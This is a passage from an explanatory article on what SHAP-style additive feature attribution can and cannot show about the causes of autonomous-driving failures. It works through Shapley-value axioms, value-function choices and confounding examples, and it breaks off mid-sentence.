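# What additive feature attribution methods can and cannot establish about causes of failures in autonomous driving

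## Driving systems, their failures and three kinds of causal question

Additive feature attribution explains a machine-learning model's output by dividing it among the model's inputs. Each input, or "feature", receives a score, and the scores add up to the difference between that output and a reference output. Suppose a network in an automated car estimates a 0.8 probability that the vehicle in the next lane will cut in, and its average estimate over many recorded scenes is 0.3. An attribution method might assign 0.3 of the 0.5 difference to the blinking turn signal, 0.15 to the vehicle's sideways speed and 0.05 to the gap ahead. With camera images, the scores usually go to patches of pixels, and engineers draw them as a heat map. The best-known methods belong to the SHAP family, which takes its rule for dividing the output from cooperative game theory.

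Engineers use such scores to study the models inside automated vehicles, but the features that rank highest after a failure are not necessarily its causes. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024), a review of 84 publications, warns that importance "must not be conflated with actual causality", because one can often alter an important feature without changing the prediction. This objection applies even when the question is only what caused the model's prediction. A crash also involves the road, the weather, other drivers and much software that the attribution does not cover.

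### From sensor data to motion

The traditional design for an automated car is a chain of separate software components called the driving stack. Localization estimates where the car is. Perception turns camera images, radar returns and lidar scans (lidar measures distance with laser pulses) into objects, lanes and signs. Prediction estimates where other road users will go over the next few seconds. Planning determines what the car will do at several scales. In the division used by Kuznietsov and colleagues, mission planning selects a route through the road network, behavior planning selects a maneuver such as yielding, and motion planning computes a collision-free path that the car can physically follow. Control works the steering, throttle and brakes to keep the car on that path.

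If perception places a pedestrian stepping off a curb two meters from their true position, prediction extrapolates from the wrong spot, the planner leaves room in the wrong spot, and control executes the plan correctly. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the standing weakness of modular designs, because later stages can amplify the noise from earlier ones. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) emphasizes a compensating strength, which is that separate components make errors easier to trace. An investigator can check the object list, then the predicted paths, then the plan. Tracing the error still takes some care, since the planner in this example produced a dangerous trajectory even though it worked exactly as intended on the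 data it had.

End-to-end models replace most of the chain with a single neural network that maps sensor data to a trajectory or control commands. Developers train them to imitate recorded human driving or to maximize a reward through trial and error (reinforcement learning). Control often stays outside the network, and some designs keep recognizable perception and planning stages within it. Joint training tunes every stage toward good driving instead of its own intermediate target. But investigators lose many of the checkpoints, which is a large part of why feature attribution appeals to people who work on these systems.

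Vision-language-action models (VLAs) add language. According to *DriveAction* (2025), a benchmark for such models, developers had earlier attached vision-language models to end-to-end drivers as separate modules that offered occasional suggestions; VLAs integrate the two more deeply. Hu and colleagues write the general form as

a = H(F(x)),

where x bundles the camera images, any lidar data, the car's own speed and steering state, and instructions in words; F is a large vision-language model; and H is an "action head" that turns F's internal representation into an action a. The action may be a series of waypoints, a profile of speed and curvature, direct steering and brake commands, or a phrase such as "turn left". In dual-system designs the language model only guides a separate planner, which can enforce physical and safety limits.

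*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) introduces a driving model from the chip company NVIDIA. The model takes images from several cameras and the car's recent motion, and it produces a short text, which NVIDIA calls a Chain of Causation, and a trajectory of about six seconds. The trajectory consists of 64 future points, ten per second, each with a two-dimensional position and a heading, which makes 192 numbers. An additive method divides only one number at a time among the inputs, so anyone who wants to attribute the trajectory first has to choose a number that summarizes it, such as the lateral position after two seconds or the hardest braking. This choice can change how the inputs are ranked.

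The text the model writes before the trajectory links the driving decision to things in the scene, but it doesn't necessarily identify what caused the trajectory. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how the part of Alpamayo that produces the motion starts from random noise and refines it into acceleration and curvature values, drawing at every layer on the language model's stored internal states. Those states cover the images and the car's motion history as well as the text, so a pedestrian in the image can affect the trajectory independently of the sentence about the pedestrian. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that reinforcement learning raised the consistency of reasoning and action by 37%. Since that consistency depends on training, how far a given statement governed a given maneuver has to be tested. The newest version may produce no statement at all. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning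 Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) presents this version, Alpamayo 2 Edge, as a two-billion-parameter model for in-vehicle hardware that generates reasoning only when needed, to save computation in routine driving.

### What counts as a failure

*Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) defines a failure as a case in which the system violates its specification. Its example is a simulated car with a neural controller trained to drive it to the end of an obstructed track without a collision. A function takes the whole trajectory and returns 1 if the car completed the task and 0 if it did not.

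On real roads the specification has many layers, and a car can violate one without violating the others. Perception can miss an obstacle. Kuznietsov and colleagues cite work showing that pedestrian detectors miss children and people with darker skin more often, which is a failure whether or not a car hits anyone. Perception can also report an obstacle that is not there, and the car then brakes hard for no reason. A planner can produce a bad trajectory from a correct picture of the scene. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that, in simulation, its model left the road 35% less often and came too close to another road user 25% less often than a version that outputs trajectories without reasoning. A car can also break a rule without harming anyone, as when it runs a red light on an empty street. A collision may involve no failure of the driving system, as when another driver hits a car that is waiting correctly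 at a junction.

An attribution method divides one model's output among its input features, usually at a single moment. But a collision depends on the whole drive, which involves many model outputs, and the car's own movements change what its sensors pick up next. An engineer therefore needs something beyond the attribution to connect the model's output to the collision.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

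The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels, which *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) matches to seeing, doing and imagining. Questions of association concern what an observation indicates, such as whether cars with their wipers running overshoot their planned stopping points more often. Questions of intervention concern what an action would change, such as whether overshoots would become rarer if somebody switched all the wipers off. Counterfactual questions concern what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, such as whether a car that overshot with its wipers on would have stopped in time with them off.

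The notation distinguishes observing a variable's value from setting it. P(y | x) is the probability of y among cases where x holds. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y when someone sets x from outside, regardless of what would otherwise have determined it. The two differ whenever x and y have a common cause, called a confounder. Rain is a confounder here because it starts the wipers and makes the road slippery.

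Some invented figures show how large the gap can be. Let it rain on 20% of drives. Wipers run on 90% of rainy drives and on 5% of dry ones, to clean the glass. Cars overshoot on 10% of rainy drives and 1% of dry ones, and the wipers make no difference to that. Among drives with the wipers on, about 82% are rainy, and the overshoot rate comes to 8.4%. With the wipers off it is 1.2%. A model that predicts overshoots from logged vehicle signals, with no rain sensor among them, would do well to lean on the wiper signal, and an attribution method would be right to give that signal a high score. To find the effect of *switching* the wipers, one compares like with like in each kind of weather and then weights by how common the weather is:

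P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, s) P(s), summed over the states s of the confounder.

The result is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8% whether the wipers are on or off, so rain accounts for the entire sevenfold difference in the logs.

We need a model of what affects what to know that we should adjust for rain. Pearl's theory represents this model as a directed graph, with variables as nodes and possible direct influences as arrows: rain → wipers, and rain → road friction → braking distance. *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* (Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) points out that the causal information is in the missing arrows. An arrow only allows for an influence, whereas leaving out the arrow between wipers and friction is a claim that neither directly affects the other.

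A structural causal model also gives each variable an equation and assigns a probability distribution to the background factors that the model leaves unexplained. The equation for braking distance comes from elementary physics and is d = v² / (2μg), where v is the speed, μ is the coefficient of friction between tire and road, and g is the acceleration of gravity. To compute the effect of an intervention on a variable, one replaces that variable's equation with the chosen value and solves the remaining equations as before.

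The same model can answer a counterfactual question. Suppose a car braked from 50 km/h with an obstacle 20 meters ahead, and hit it. The log shows a deceleration of 3.9 m/s², which puts μ at 0.4 (the threshold below which Koopmann and colleagues call friction "reduced"). At that friction, the car needed almost 25 meters to stop. With the same friction but a speed of 40 km/h, it would have stopped in under 16 meters, so braking at the same point would have avoided the collision. The log alone could not have provided this answer, which also required the model's equation.

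Bareinboim and colleagues prove more generally that, for almost all structural causal models (in a precise mathematical sense), data from one level do not determine the answers at higher levels. A fleet operator with a billion kilometers of passive recordings and no causal assumptions therefore cannot say what a change would do. Adding a partial causal graph often makes the recordings sufficient, as in the wiper example, but the conclusion then depends on the graph being correct.

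Researchers could run experiments instead, but this is difficult in traffic. Koopmann and colleagues note that trials on public roads are ethically defensible only if researchers can expect them not to increase the danger, so nobody may create black ice to study braking, for example. Simulators and proving grounds avoid this problem, but their results carry over to the road only if interventions have the same effects in both settings.

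### What "why did it fail?" can mean

Philosophers distinguish general causation from actual causation, which concerns particular events. "Drowsy driving causes crashes", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022), is a general claim that can be true even though most drowsy drivers do not crash. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, illustrates actual causation with the claim that a car's faulty brakes, not the pouring rain or the driver's drunkenness, caused a particular accident. That claim can be true even though rain and drunk driving cause accidents in general.

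General causal claims help engineers at design time, as *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) observes, and actual causal claims help them in the post-mortem. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) gives the example of two drivers at a junction, where Alice is texting and Bob runs a red light. Before the collision, it makes sense to ask how likely each behavior is to lead to one. Afterwards, both behaviors have occurred, so their probabilities no longer matter and the question is why these two cars collided. Under the usual legal test, an act is a cause if the harm would not have occurred without it. This test gives the wrong answer when a backup cause would have produced the harm anyway. For example, if a car's camera misses a pedestrian and its emergency brake was already dead, the collision would have occurred even without the camera's error. Correcting the test requires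 the formal definitions of actual causality that Halpern and others have developed.

Attribution adds a question about the model alone, so "why did it fail?" can mean any of three questions. A case from Atakishiyev and colleagues illustrates all three. A car's autopilot mistook the edge markings of an exit lane for those of its own lane, steered right and went off the road.

The model question is which inputs affected this model's output. Here the answer might be that the bright line on the right contributed most of the steering angle. One can investigate this offline by rerunning the network with parts of the image changed. It is a kind of causal question, but it concerns the program rather than events on the road.

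The rate question is which condition or component, if changed, would change how often such failures occur. Would cars take fewer wrong exits if the road authority repainted the markings, or if the developer added a map check? This is an interventional question about the world, and confounders can bias the answer. For example, worn markings may be most common on old roads with awkward exits, which could themselves cause cars to take wrong exits.

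The incident question is what caused this car to leave the road on this occasion. The lane markings may have been the cause. Or the car may have had a map check that stopped running ten minutes earlier, or its localization may have been off by a lane, so that it would have taken the exit even if the markings had been perfect.

A correct answer to one of these questions can still mislead about the others. If the network depends on the right-hand line in every drive, including the thousands in which it kept its lane, a high score for the line describes the model correctly but does little to identify what went wrong this time. A map check could halve the rate of wrong exits across a fleet, even if it would have made no difference to this one. Any evidence about a driving failure, whether a SHAP ranking, a simulator study or a crash reconstruction, therefore has to be judged by which of the three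 questions it answers.

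## How Shapley values divide a model's output among its inputs

SHAP is based on the mathematician Lloyd Shapley's 1953 method for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament in which two parties hold 49 seats each and a third holds 2. Any two parties can pass a bill together, and none can pass one alone. Shapley's method considers only what each participant adds to the groups it could join, so each party gets a third of the credit despite the difference in seats.

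In a prediction model, the inputs are the players and the output is what they share.

### Players, output and baseline

An engineer has to choose the players before computing anything. They can be pixels, patches of an image, whole cameras, moments in the car's recent past, or columns in a table of crash data. *Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026) examines networks that predict the path of one vehicle, and uses the other road users around it as players. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) scores learned features inside an end-to-end driving model. Each player gets one score however much it contains, so if the whole front camera is one player, no score can separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the brake lights below it.

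The output has to be a single number, so a path must first be summarized as one. This applies to Alpamayo and to the planners in *Can Attribution Predict Planning Errors?* (2026), which produce a continuous path from six camera views. Jost and colleagues divide up the prediction's error instead of the predicted path. They mostly measure the error by how low a probability the network had assigned to the path that the vehicle then took. A road user with a negative score improved the prediction. Engineers can compute such scores only once they know the true path.

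The baseline is the input, or distribution of inputs, used for comparison. For path prediction, *You Mostly Walk Alone* (2021) compares the target vehicle's past motion with that of a stationary vehicle, and compares the scene with neighbors to the same scene with the neighbors removed. Another common baseline is the average over a data set, and the scores then explain why this output differs from the typical one.

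The value function v combines these choices. For any set S of players, v(S) is the output assigned to the model when it has only the features in S. Most networks cannot run with inputs missing, so the missing values have to be filled in. They can be taken from one reference scene or sampled from recorded drives. The samples can come from all the recorded drives or only from those that resemble the known part of the scene, and this choice affects what a score means causally.

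### Glare and speed

Suppose a network computes an emergency-braking score between 0 and 1 from two inputs, the amount of glare in the camera image and the car's speed. On one fast drive into low sun the score reaches 0.8, although the road is empty. The engineer fills in typical values for one input, then the other, then both, and gets

v(none) = 0.1, v(glare) = 0.3, v(speed) = 0.2, v(both) = 0.8.

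The players join one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in v when it joins. With two players, there are two orders.

| Order | Added by glare | Added by speed |
|---|---|---|
| Glare, then speed | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 |
| Speed, then glare | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The averages are the Shapley values. They sum to 0.7, which is the difference between this output and the baseline output. For n players forming the set N, the value of player i is

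φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over all sets S that do not contain i.

The first bracket is the share of all n! orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second is the change in the model's output when i is added to S.

Setting glare to its typical value and leaving the speed alone lowers the braking score from 0.8 to 0.2, a drop of 0.6. Glare's Shapley value is only 0.4 because it averages that drop with the 0.2 that glare adds at a typical speed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, loosely describes one common version of Shapley values as the change in the prediction "if I forced feature i to take its baseline value", which in this example is 0.6. Suppose the car brakes whenever the score exceeds 0.25. An engineer who subtracts glare's 0.4 from 0.8 will expect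 the car to brake even without the glare, but the network's output would be 0.2 and the car would not brake.

The scores also depend on choices made before they are calculated, such as the baseline. If the engineer compares this drive only with drives into low sun, the baseline already contains the glare. The output then rises from 0.3 to 0.8, and speed gets the whole 0.5 while glare gets nothing. Sarpong and Commey show the same effect with a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), each input gets half the output, but with a baseline of (1, 0), the second input gets all of it.

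The engineer might instead explain the decision to brake, counted as 1 or 0, rather than the score behind it. With a threshold of 0.5, only glare and speed together trigger the brakes, so each gets half the credit. With a threshold of 0.25, glare alone triggers the brakes but speed alone does not, so glare gets all the credit.

### The axioms

Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that satisfies four axioms for every possible v.

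Efficiency requires the scores to add up to v(all) − v(none). In the braking example, nothing remains unexplained only because the whole difference is divided among the listed inputs. Symmetry requires equal scores for two players that add the same amount to every group. If a network brakes when either of two radars reports an obstacle, and both do, each radar gets half the credit. The null-player axiom requires a score of zero for a player that never changes v. The seat-heater signal might be such a player, though whether an input that the code ignores can still change v depends on how v fills in missing inputs. Linearity means that if the steering command is the average of two networks' commands, each input's score for the combined command is the average of its scores for the two separate commands.

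The braking example shows why these axioms leave only one answer. The 0.7 consists of 0.2 that needs only glare, 0.1 that needs only speed, and 0.4 that appears only when both are present. The null-player axiom and efficiency assign the first part entirely to glare and the second entirely to speed. Symmetry and efficiency split the third equally. Linearity then lets us add the parts, which again gives 0.4 for glare and 0.3 for speed. Sarpong and Commey outline the general proof in this form, since every v breaks up into such parts in exactly one way. The equal split of the joint 0.4 comes from the symmetry axiom, and no measurement of the network could confirm or refute it.

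Beechey and colleagues say that the null-player axiom follows from the other three. This seems to be a mistake, because giving every input an equal share of the total satisfies the other three but credits inputs that do nothing.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP and defined the wider class of additive methods. A method belongs to the class if its explanation has the form

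g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ,

where zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is missing. They showed that six existing methods had this form and that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions within it. Two of these are that the scores add up to the output and that missing features get zero. The third, consistency, concerns changes to the model: if developers retrain the braking network so that glare adds at least as much as before in every combination, glare's score cannot fall. But the theorem takes v as given, as Sarpong and Commey point out, so it provides no help in choosing v.

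### The cost, and ways around it

The formula requires v for every subset of the players, and n players have 2ⁿ subsets. Six cameras have 64 subsets, which is manageable, but thirty road users have more than a billion, and each v(S) may be an average over many runs of the network. Sarpong and Commey consider exact computation generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, unless the model has exploitable structure.

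The simplest shortcut is to sample. Jost and colleagues draw random orders of the road users, add them one at a time in each order, and average each road user's contribution across the orders. The estimate is right on average, and using four times as many orders halves its typical error.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, turns the problem into a regression. It evaluates v for a sample of subsets and fits the additive formula g to the results by weighted least squares. A subset of size s gets the weight

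(n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ],

where C(n, s) is the number of subsets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full set, which forces g to match v exactly at both ends. In the braking example the two scores must therefore sum to 0.7, and the regression brings 0.1 + φ(glare) as close as possible to 0.3 and 0.1 + φ(speed) as close as possible to 0.2. The best compromise is again 0.4 and 0.3, with both predictions 0.2 too high. Fitting all the scores together takes fewer runs of the model than sampling orders does for similar accuracy.

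TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values without enumerating the subsets, but only for models built from decision trees. Because a tree has a limited number of leaves, the algorithm in *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) can track how all the subsets would spread over them, in time proportional to T × L × D² for T trees with L leaves and depth D. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues estimated that a sampling method would have needed almost two days of processor time to explain the predictions in their kidney-disease data. Driving networks are not trees, so TreeSHAP is mostly useful for models of tabular data, such as crash records.

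### Integrated gradients

Images have too many pixels for most of this. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, calculate that for an image of 100 by 100 pixels a single random order takes 10,000 runs of the network. Their own method, integrated gradients, needs between 20 and 300 gradient computations. It starts at a baseline image x′, often plain black, and moves in a straight line to the actual image x. Along the way it measures how strongly the output F responds to each pixel, and it adds up the responses:

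IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The scores sum to F(x) − F(x′) by the fundamental theorem of calculus, so this method is also additive. Using only the gradient at the actual image would take even less computation, but it can miss important inputs. Sarpong and Commey give the example F(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1 but has a gradient of only 0.034 at x = 1 because the curve has flattened. A braking score close to its maximum would behave the same way.

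The first factor in the formula, xᵢ − xᵢ′, is zero for a black pixel when the baseline is black, so its attribution is zero however much the network relies on it. An engineer who wants to know whether the network used the pixels of a dark car at night therefore needs a different baseline.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can divide the same total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them on the minimum of two numbers. For example, a planner might cap its speed at the lower of two limits, 10 m/s for visibility and 30 m/s by law, with a baseline of zero for both. On the straight line from the baseline, the visibility limit is always the lower one, so integrated gradients give it all 10 m/s. Shapley values give each limit 5 m/s, because raising either one alone leaves the cap at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one result to the other "somewhat subjective".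 They argued that the straight line is the only path that treats symmetric inputs alike, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) reports that others found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it characterizes the method in four ways under different sets of axioms.

### Explaining a substitute for the driving system

Sometimes engineers cannot run the driving software on altered inputs, or don't understand its internals well enough to do so. They can instead train a simpler model, called a surrogate, to imitate the software, and explain the surrogate. *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour* (Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to unmanned boats. The researchers recorded five state variables in ten simulated missions, trained a decision tree to predict which of six behaviors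 the boat was performing, and computed Shapley values for the tree. The tree was around 90% accurate in simulation and 99% accurate on 1,331 records from a trial on the Charles River in Boston, where one of the six behaviors did not occur.

One of the team's four worked scenarios produced a false explanation because a progress variable did not reflect that a survey had begun. The team suspected that many of the tree's errors came from an internal state of the autonomy software that was not among the tree's inputs. Shapley values for the tree could not attribute any of its output to that state.

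Even a highly accurate surrogate may rely on different inputs from the system it imitates. If the driving software responds to a rain sensor and the wipers always run in rain, a surrogate could match every decision from the wiper signal alone, and SHAP would attribute the decisions to the wipers. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) states more generally that most of the information gained from explaining a surrogate comes from the surrogate's structure, not from the system it stands for.

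Other studies explain a model that predicts something about the driving system instead of imitating it. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only and a lidar-only detector over the same scenes and labeled each object by which detectors found it. They then trained a tree-based classifier to predict the label from attributes such as the object's distance, category and number of lidar points. The Shapley values describe this classifier, not the detectors. For the baseline, they compare each object only with others in the same distance band, since a pedestrian 45 meters away could never return the hundreds of lidar points of a nearby truck. They rank the attributes by average absolute score, which discards the direction of each contribution, and these averages no longer add up to a difference in output. *Not All Synthetic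 Data Are Equal* (2026) applies SHAP to a model that predicts injury severity in automated-vehicle crashes. The scores reflect how that model uses the crash records, and the calculation doesn't involve the driving system.

### Policies learned by trial and error

A reinforcement-learning policy assigns a probability to each possible action, and an engineer can divide that probability among the features the vehicle observes. Beechey and colleagues describe an automated vehicle that navigates by road signs showing the direction and distance to its destination. At the first junction, the sign points right and the vehicle turns right. To score direction and distance, the engineer has to know what the vehicle would do with part of the sign hidden, which the policy does not specify.

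Beechey and colleagues consider two possible agents. Agent A follows the direction if it is visible and otherwise chooses at random. Agent B turns right if it sees either the direction "right" or the distance of 10 miles, and otherwise chooses at random. Both always turn right when the whole sign is visible, and do so half the time when none of it is. The direction scores 0.5 and the distance 0 for agent A, while each scores 0.25 for agent B. The two agents would produce identical logs at this junction when the sign is fully visible, so one could not tell from those logs which scores are correct.

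The framework needs a general rule for how the policy acts when some features are hidden. Beechey and colleagues average the policy's action probabilities over the states it visits that share the known features, weighting each state by how often the policy visits it. Among all policies that have only those features, this average is the closest to the original in mean squared error. They reject retraining the policy on fewer features because the new policy would solve a different problem. They also reject a special "unknown" value because a policy trained without that value would not necessarily treat it as missing information. Their rule is sensible, but it describes an averaged policy that was never used to drive the car.

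The junction also shows that a feature can influence an agent's behavior without influencing the outcome. The left and right routes to the destination are equally long, so the sign affects which way the agent turns but not how far it travels. Beechey and colleagues therefore define a separate calculation for outcomes, in which hiding a feature can change the agent's actions and, through them, the outcome.

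### What a score reports

Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions. Their taxonomy sorts the methods by five choices: the value function, the reference input, the path from the reference to the actual input, the distribution of altered inputs, and the rule some methods use to pass a quantity backward through a network's layers. They cite Krishna and colleagues' comparison of six methods, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They think such disagreement tells us about the model only if the methods use the same choices.

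One proposed checklist, not yet an accepted standard, has ten items to report. The first four are the model and its exact output, what counts as a feature, the baseline, and the value function. The next three are the path or sampling scheme, the axioms that hold, and the sample sizes and random seeds. The last three are evidence: a sanity check (such as whether randomizing the network's weights changes the scores), a measure of faithfulness or stability, and the known failure modes that might apply. For the braking network, the exact output and the baseline alone determine whether glare gets 0.4, nothing, half the credit or all of it.

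Once an engineer has fixed these choices, glare's score of 0.4 is exact, apart from any sampling error, and anyone with the network and the same reference data can recompute it. But the score answers only the model question. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) distinguishes an object's true features from the values given to the algorithm, and treats only the latter as causes of the output. The score would be 0.4 whether the glare reading came from the sun, a dirty lens or a software fault, because the network would receive the same number.

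## What removing a feature means: effects on the model and effects in the world

The value function v(S) gives the model's output when only the features in S are known. Its three common definitions all keep the known features at their actual values and average the output f over possible values of the missing ones. They differ in where the missing values come from.

The conditional value function is v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], the model's average output over cases that share the known values. If the engineer knows only that it is raining, the values of the other features come from rainy drives. Beechey and colleagues average this way for reinforcement-learning policies.

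The marginal value function is v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)], where R is the set of missing features. It draws the missing values from the whole data set, so it combines the current rain signal with camera readings from both wet and dry drives.

The causal value function is v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]. The missing features take the values they would have if someone set the known features from outside. The engineer needs a causal graph of the features to work out these values.

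### One network, different scores

An example adapted from Janzing and colleagues shows how much the choice matters. A network receives two inputs, low contrast in the camera image and rain, each of which is 0 or 1. Its output equals the low-contrast input, and the rain input is unused. Rain and low contrast occur together in half of the recorded drives, and neither occurs in the rest. In the case being explained, both are present, so the output is 1, compared with an average of 1/2. The scores for the two inputs must add up to the difference, 1/2.

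| Value function | v(none) | v(contrast) | v(rain) | v(both) | Contrast's score | Rain's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Marginal | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Causal, if rain causes low contrast | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Causal, if both have a common cause | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

Only v(rain) changes between the rows. Under the conditional definition, we infer from the rain that contrast is low, so the expected output is 1. Under the marginal definition, the contrast value comes from a random drive, so the expected output stays at 1/2. Under the causal definition, v(rain) is the expected output if we made it rain. If rain causes low contrast, the output would rise to 1. But if a weather front brings both rain and mist, and only the mist lowers the contrast, making it rain without the front would leave the contrast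 unchanged.

The conditional method gives rain a score of 1/4 even though the network doesn't use it. This does not violate the null-player axiom, because the axiom applies to v and not to the network's code, and rain does change the conditional v. The problem does not depend on perfect correlation either. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, works out the linear case f = β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is ρ. The conditional score of the first feature is

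φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂).

If the model does not use the first feature, β₁ is zero, but its score is still (ρ/2)β₂x₁. With a correlation of 0.8 and both features equal to 1, the unused feature gets 40% of the credit.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value function, which is hard to compute, so their software approximated it with the marginal one by assuming that the features are independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal function is the right quantity, and that estimating the conditional average more accurately makes SHAP worse. They tested this on linear models, including models of smartphone motion data, and defined the correct answer as each coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. The marginal scores came much closer to this answer, but it is exactly what marginal Shapley values give for a linear model. The experiments therefore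 show how far conditional scores can depart from the model's coefficients, but not whether an explanation should follow the coefficients.

### Is SHAP only associational?

Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026), in *Output Type Before Quality*, compare explanation methods with the evidence that safety standards demand. They place SHAP on the lowest level of Pearl's hierarchy, association, and write that it "cannot produce" an interventional quantity E[Y | do(X = x)], however well engineers implement it. Janzing and colleagues prove what looks like the opposite for the marginal version:

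E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_R)].

The proof distinguishes a scene's true features from the values that the program receives. An engineer can overwrite the contrast value before it enters the network, which cuts the connection between the true contrast and the input. The other inputs keep their usual joint distribution, because overwriting one number in memory does not affect them. Averaging the output over that distribution gives the marginal value function. The proof makes only one causal assumption, that a program's inputs cause its output, so it does not require a causal graph of the weather.

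Both positions can hold because they concern different outcomes. For Janzing and colleagues, Y is the output of the program and "not a property of the external world". Priyadershi and colleagues discuss safety evidence about how a condition on the road, such as fog, leads to hazardous behavior. Overwriting the contrast input with 0 would change this network's output from 1 to 0. Clearing the fog would also change how far other drivers can see and how fast they drive, and rerunning the network cannot reveal those effects.

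The term "associational" is accurate for claims about the road but too broad for the mathematics, since marginal SHAP averages interventions on a program. Even for the program, a Shapley value averages several interventions, so it need not equal the effect of any one of them, as the glare example showed. The common name "interventional SHAP" can confuse readers because it does not specify that the intervention is on the program's inputs.

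### Scenes that cannot happen

To compute v(rain), the marginal method pairs rain with normal contrast, a combination that never occurred in the recorded drives. Such combinations become more common as the number of features grows. Rozenfeld's example is a person under 16 who holds a driver's license. Such combinations were absent from the training data, so the model's output for them may be arbitrary, and the scores depend on that output.

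In the rain example, the marginal scores depend entirely on these cases. A second network whose output equals the rain signal instead of the contrast input would agree with the first on every recorded drive. The conditional method would give rain and contrast 1/4 each in both networks, whereas the marginal method would give all the credit to contrast in the first network and to rain in the second. One can see the conditional result as sensible, since the networks behave identically in every scene that occurs, or as a failure to identify which signal each network uses.

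Rozenfeld replies that the impossible scenes are a practical problem, caused by sparse data and poor extrapolation, which engineers can often fix at least partly. The conditional method, in contrast, makes an error of principle by treating correlation as causation. For two features, its scores equal the average of two causal analyses, one assuming that the first feature causes the second and the other assuming the reverse. In the rain example, the first analysis would give the whole 1/2 to rain and the second would give it all to contrast, so each gets 1/4 on average. At most one of these causal directions can be real here, and if a common cause explains the correlation, neither is.

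This reply is convincing if the question is how the program works. It also matters for failures, because faults can produce combinations of inputs that never occur in normal driving. If the rain sensor sticks at 1 on a clear day, the first network will work normally and the second will not, and only the marginal scores show this difference. Engineers can also exclude some absurd combinations through their choice of baseline, as Cao and colleagues did when they compared objects only with others at a similar distance. But someone who wants to know what information the inputs carry about each other may still prefer the conditional version. Rozenfeld cites a proposal to choose between the two by purpose, which describes marginal scores as "true to the model" and conditional scores as "true to the data".

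### A correct score that misleads about the world

Suppose an operator runs an old and a new software version on equal numbers of drives. It assigns the old version mainly to the night shift, so 80% of the old version's drives are at night, compared with 20% of the new version's. Failures occur on 4% of night drives and 1% of day drives, whichever version is running. The failure rates are then

old: 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 1% = 3.4%
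new: 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.6%.

The average failure rate is 2.5%. An accurate model whose only input is the version will predict 3.4% for a drive with the old one, so SHAP will give "old" a score of +0.9 percentage points. All three value functions give this score because the model has no other feature to fill in. The score describes the model correctly, but not the effect of an update. If the operator installed the new version everywhere and kept the same schedule, half the drives would still be at night and the failure rate would still be 2.5%.

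If the engineer adds the time of day to the model, its prediction becomes 4% at night and 1% by day. For a night drive with the old version, the marginal method gives the time of day +1.5 points and the version zero. The conditional method still gives the version +0.45 points, because the version helps predict the time of day. Recording the confounder and using marginal scores therefore solves the problem in this case, but the engineer has to know that time of day matters.

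Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, ask when changing a model's input can reveal a cause in the world. They consider the average change in the prediction when one feature goes from 0 to 1 and the others stay as they are. A nonzero change identifies a direct cause of the real outcome under four conditions:

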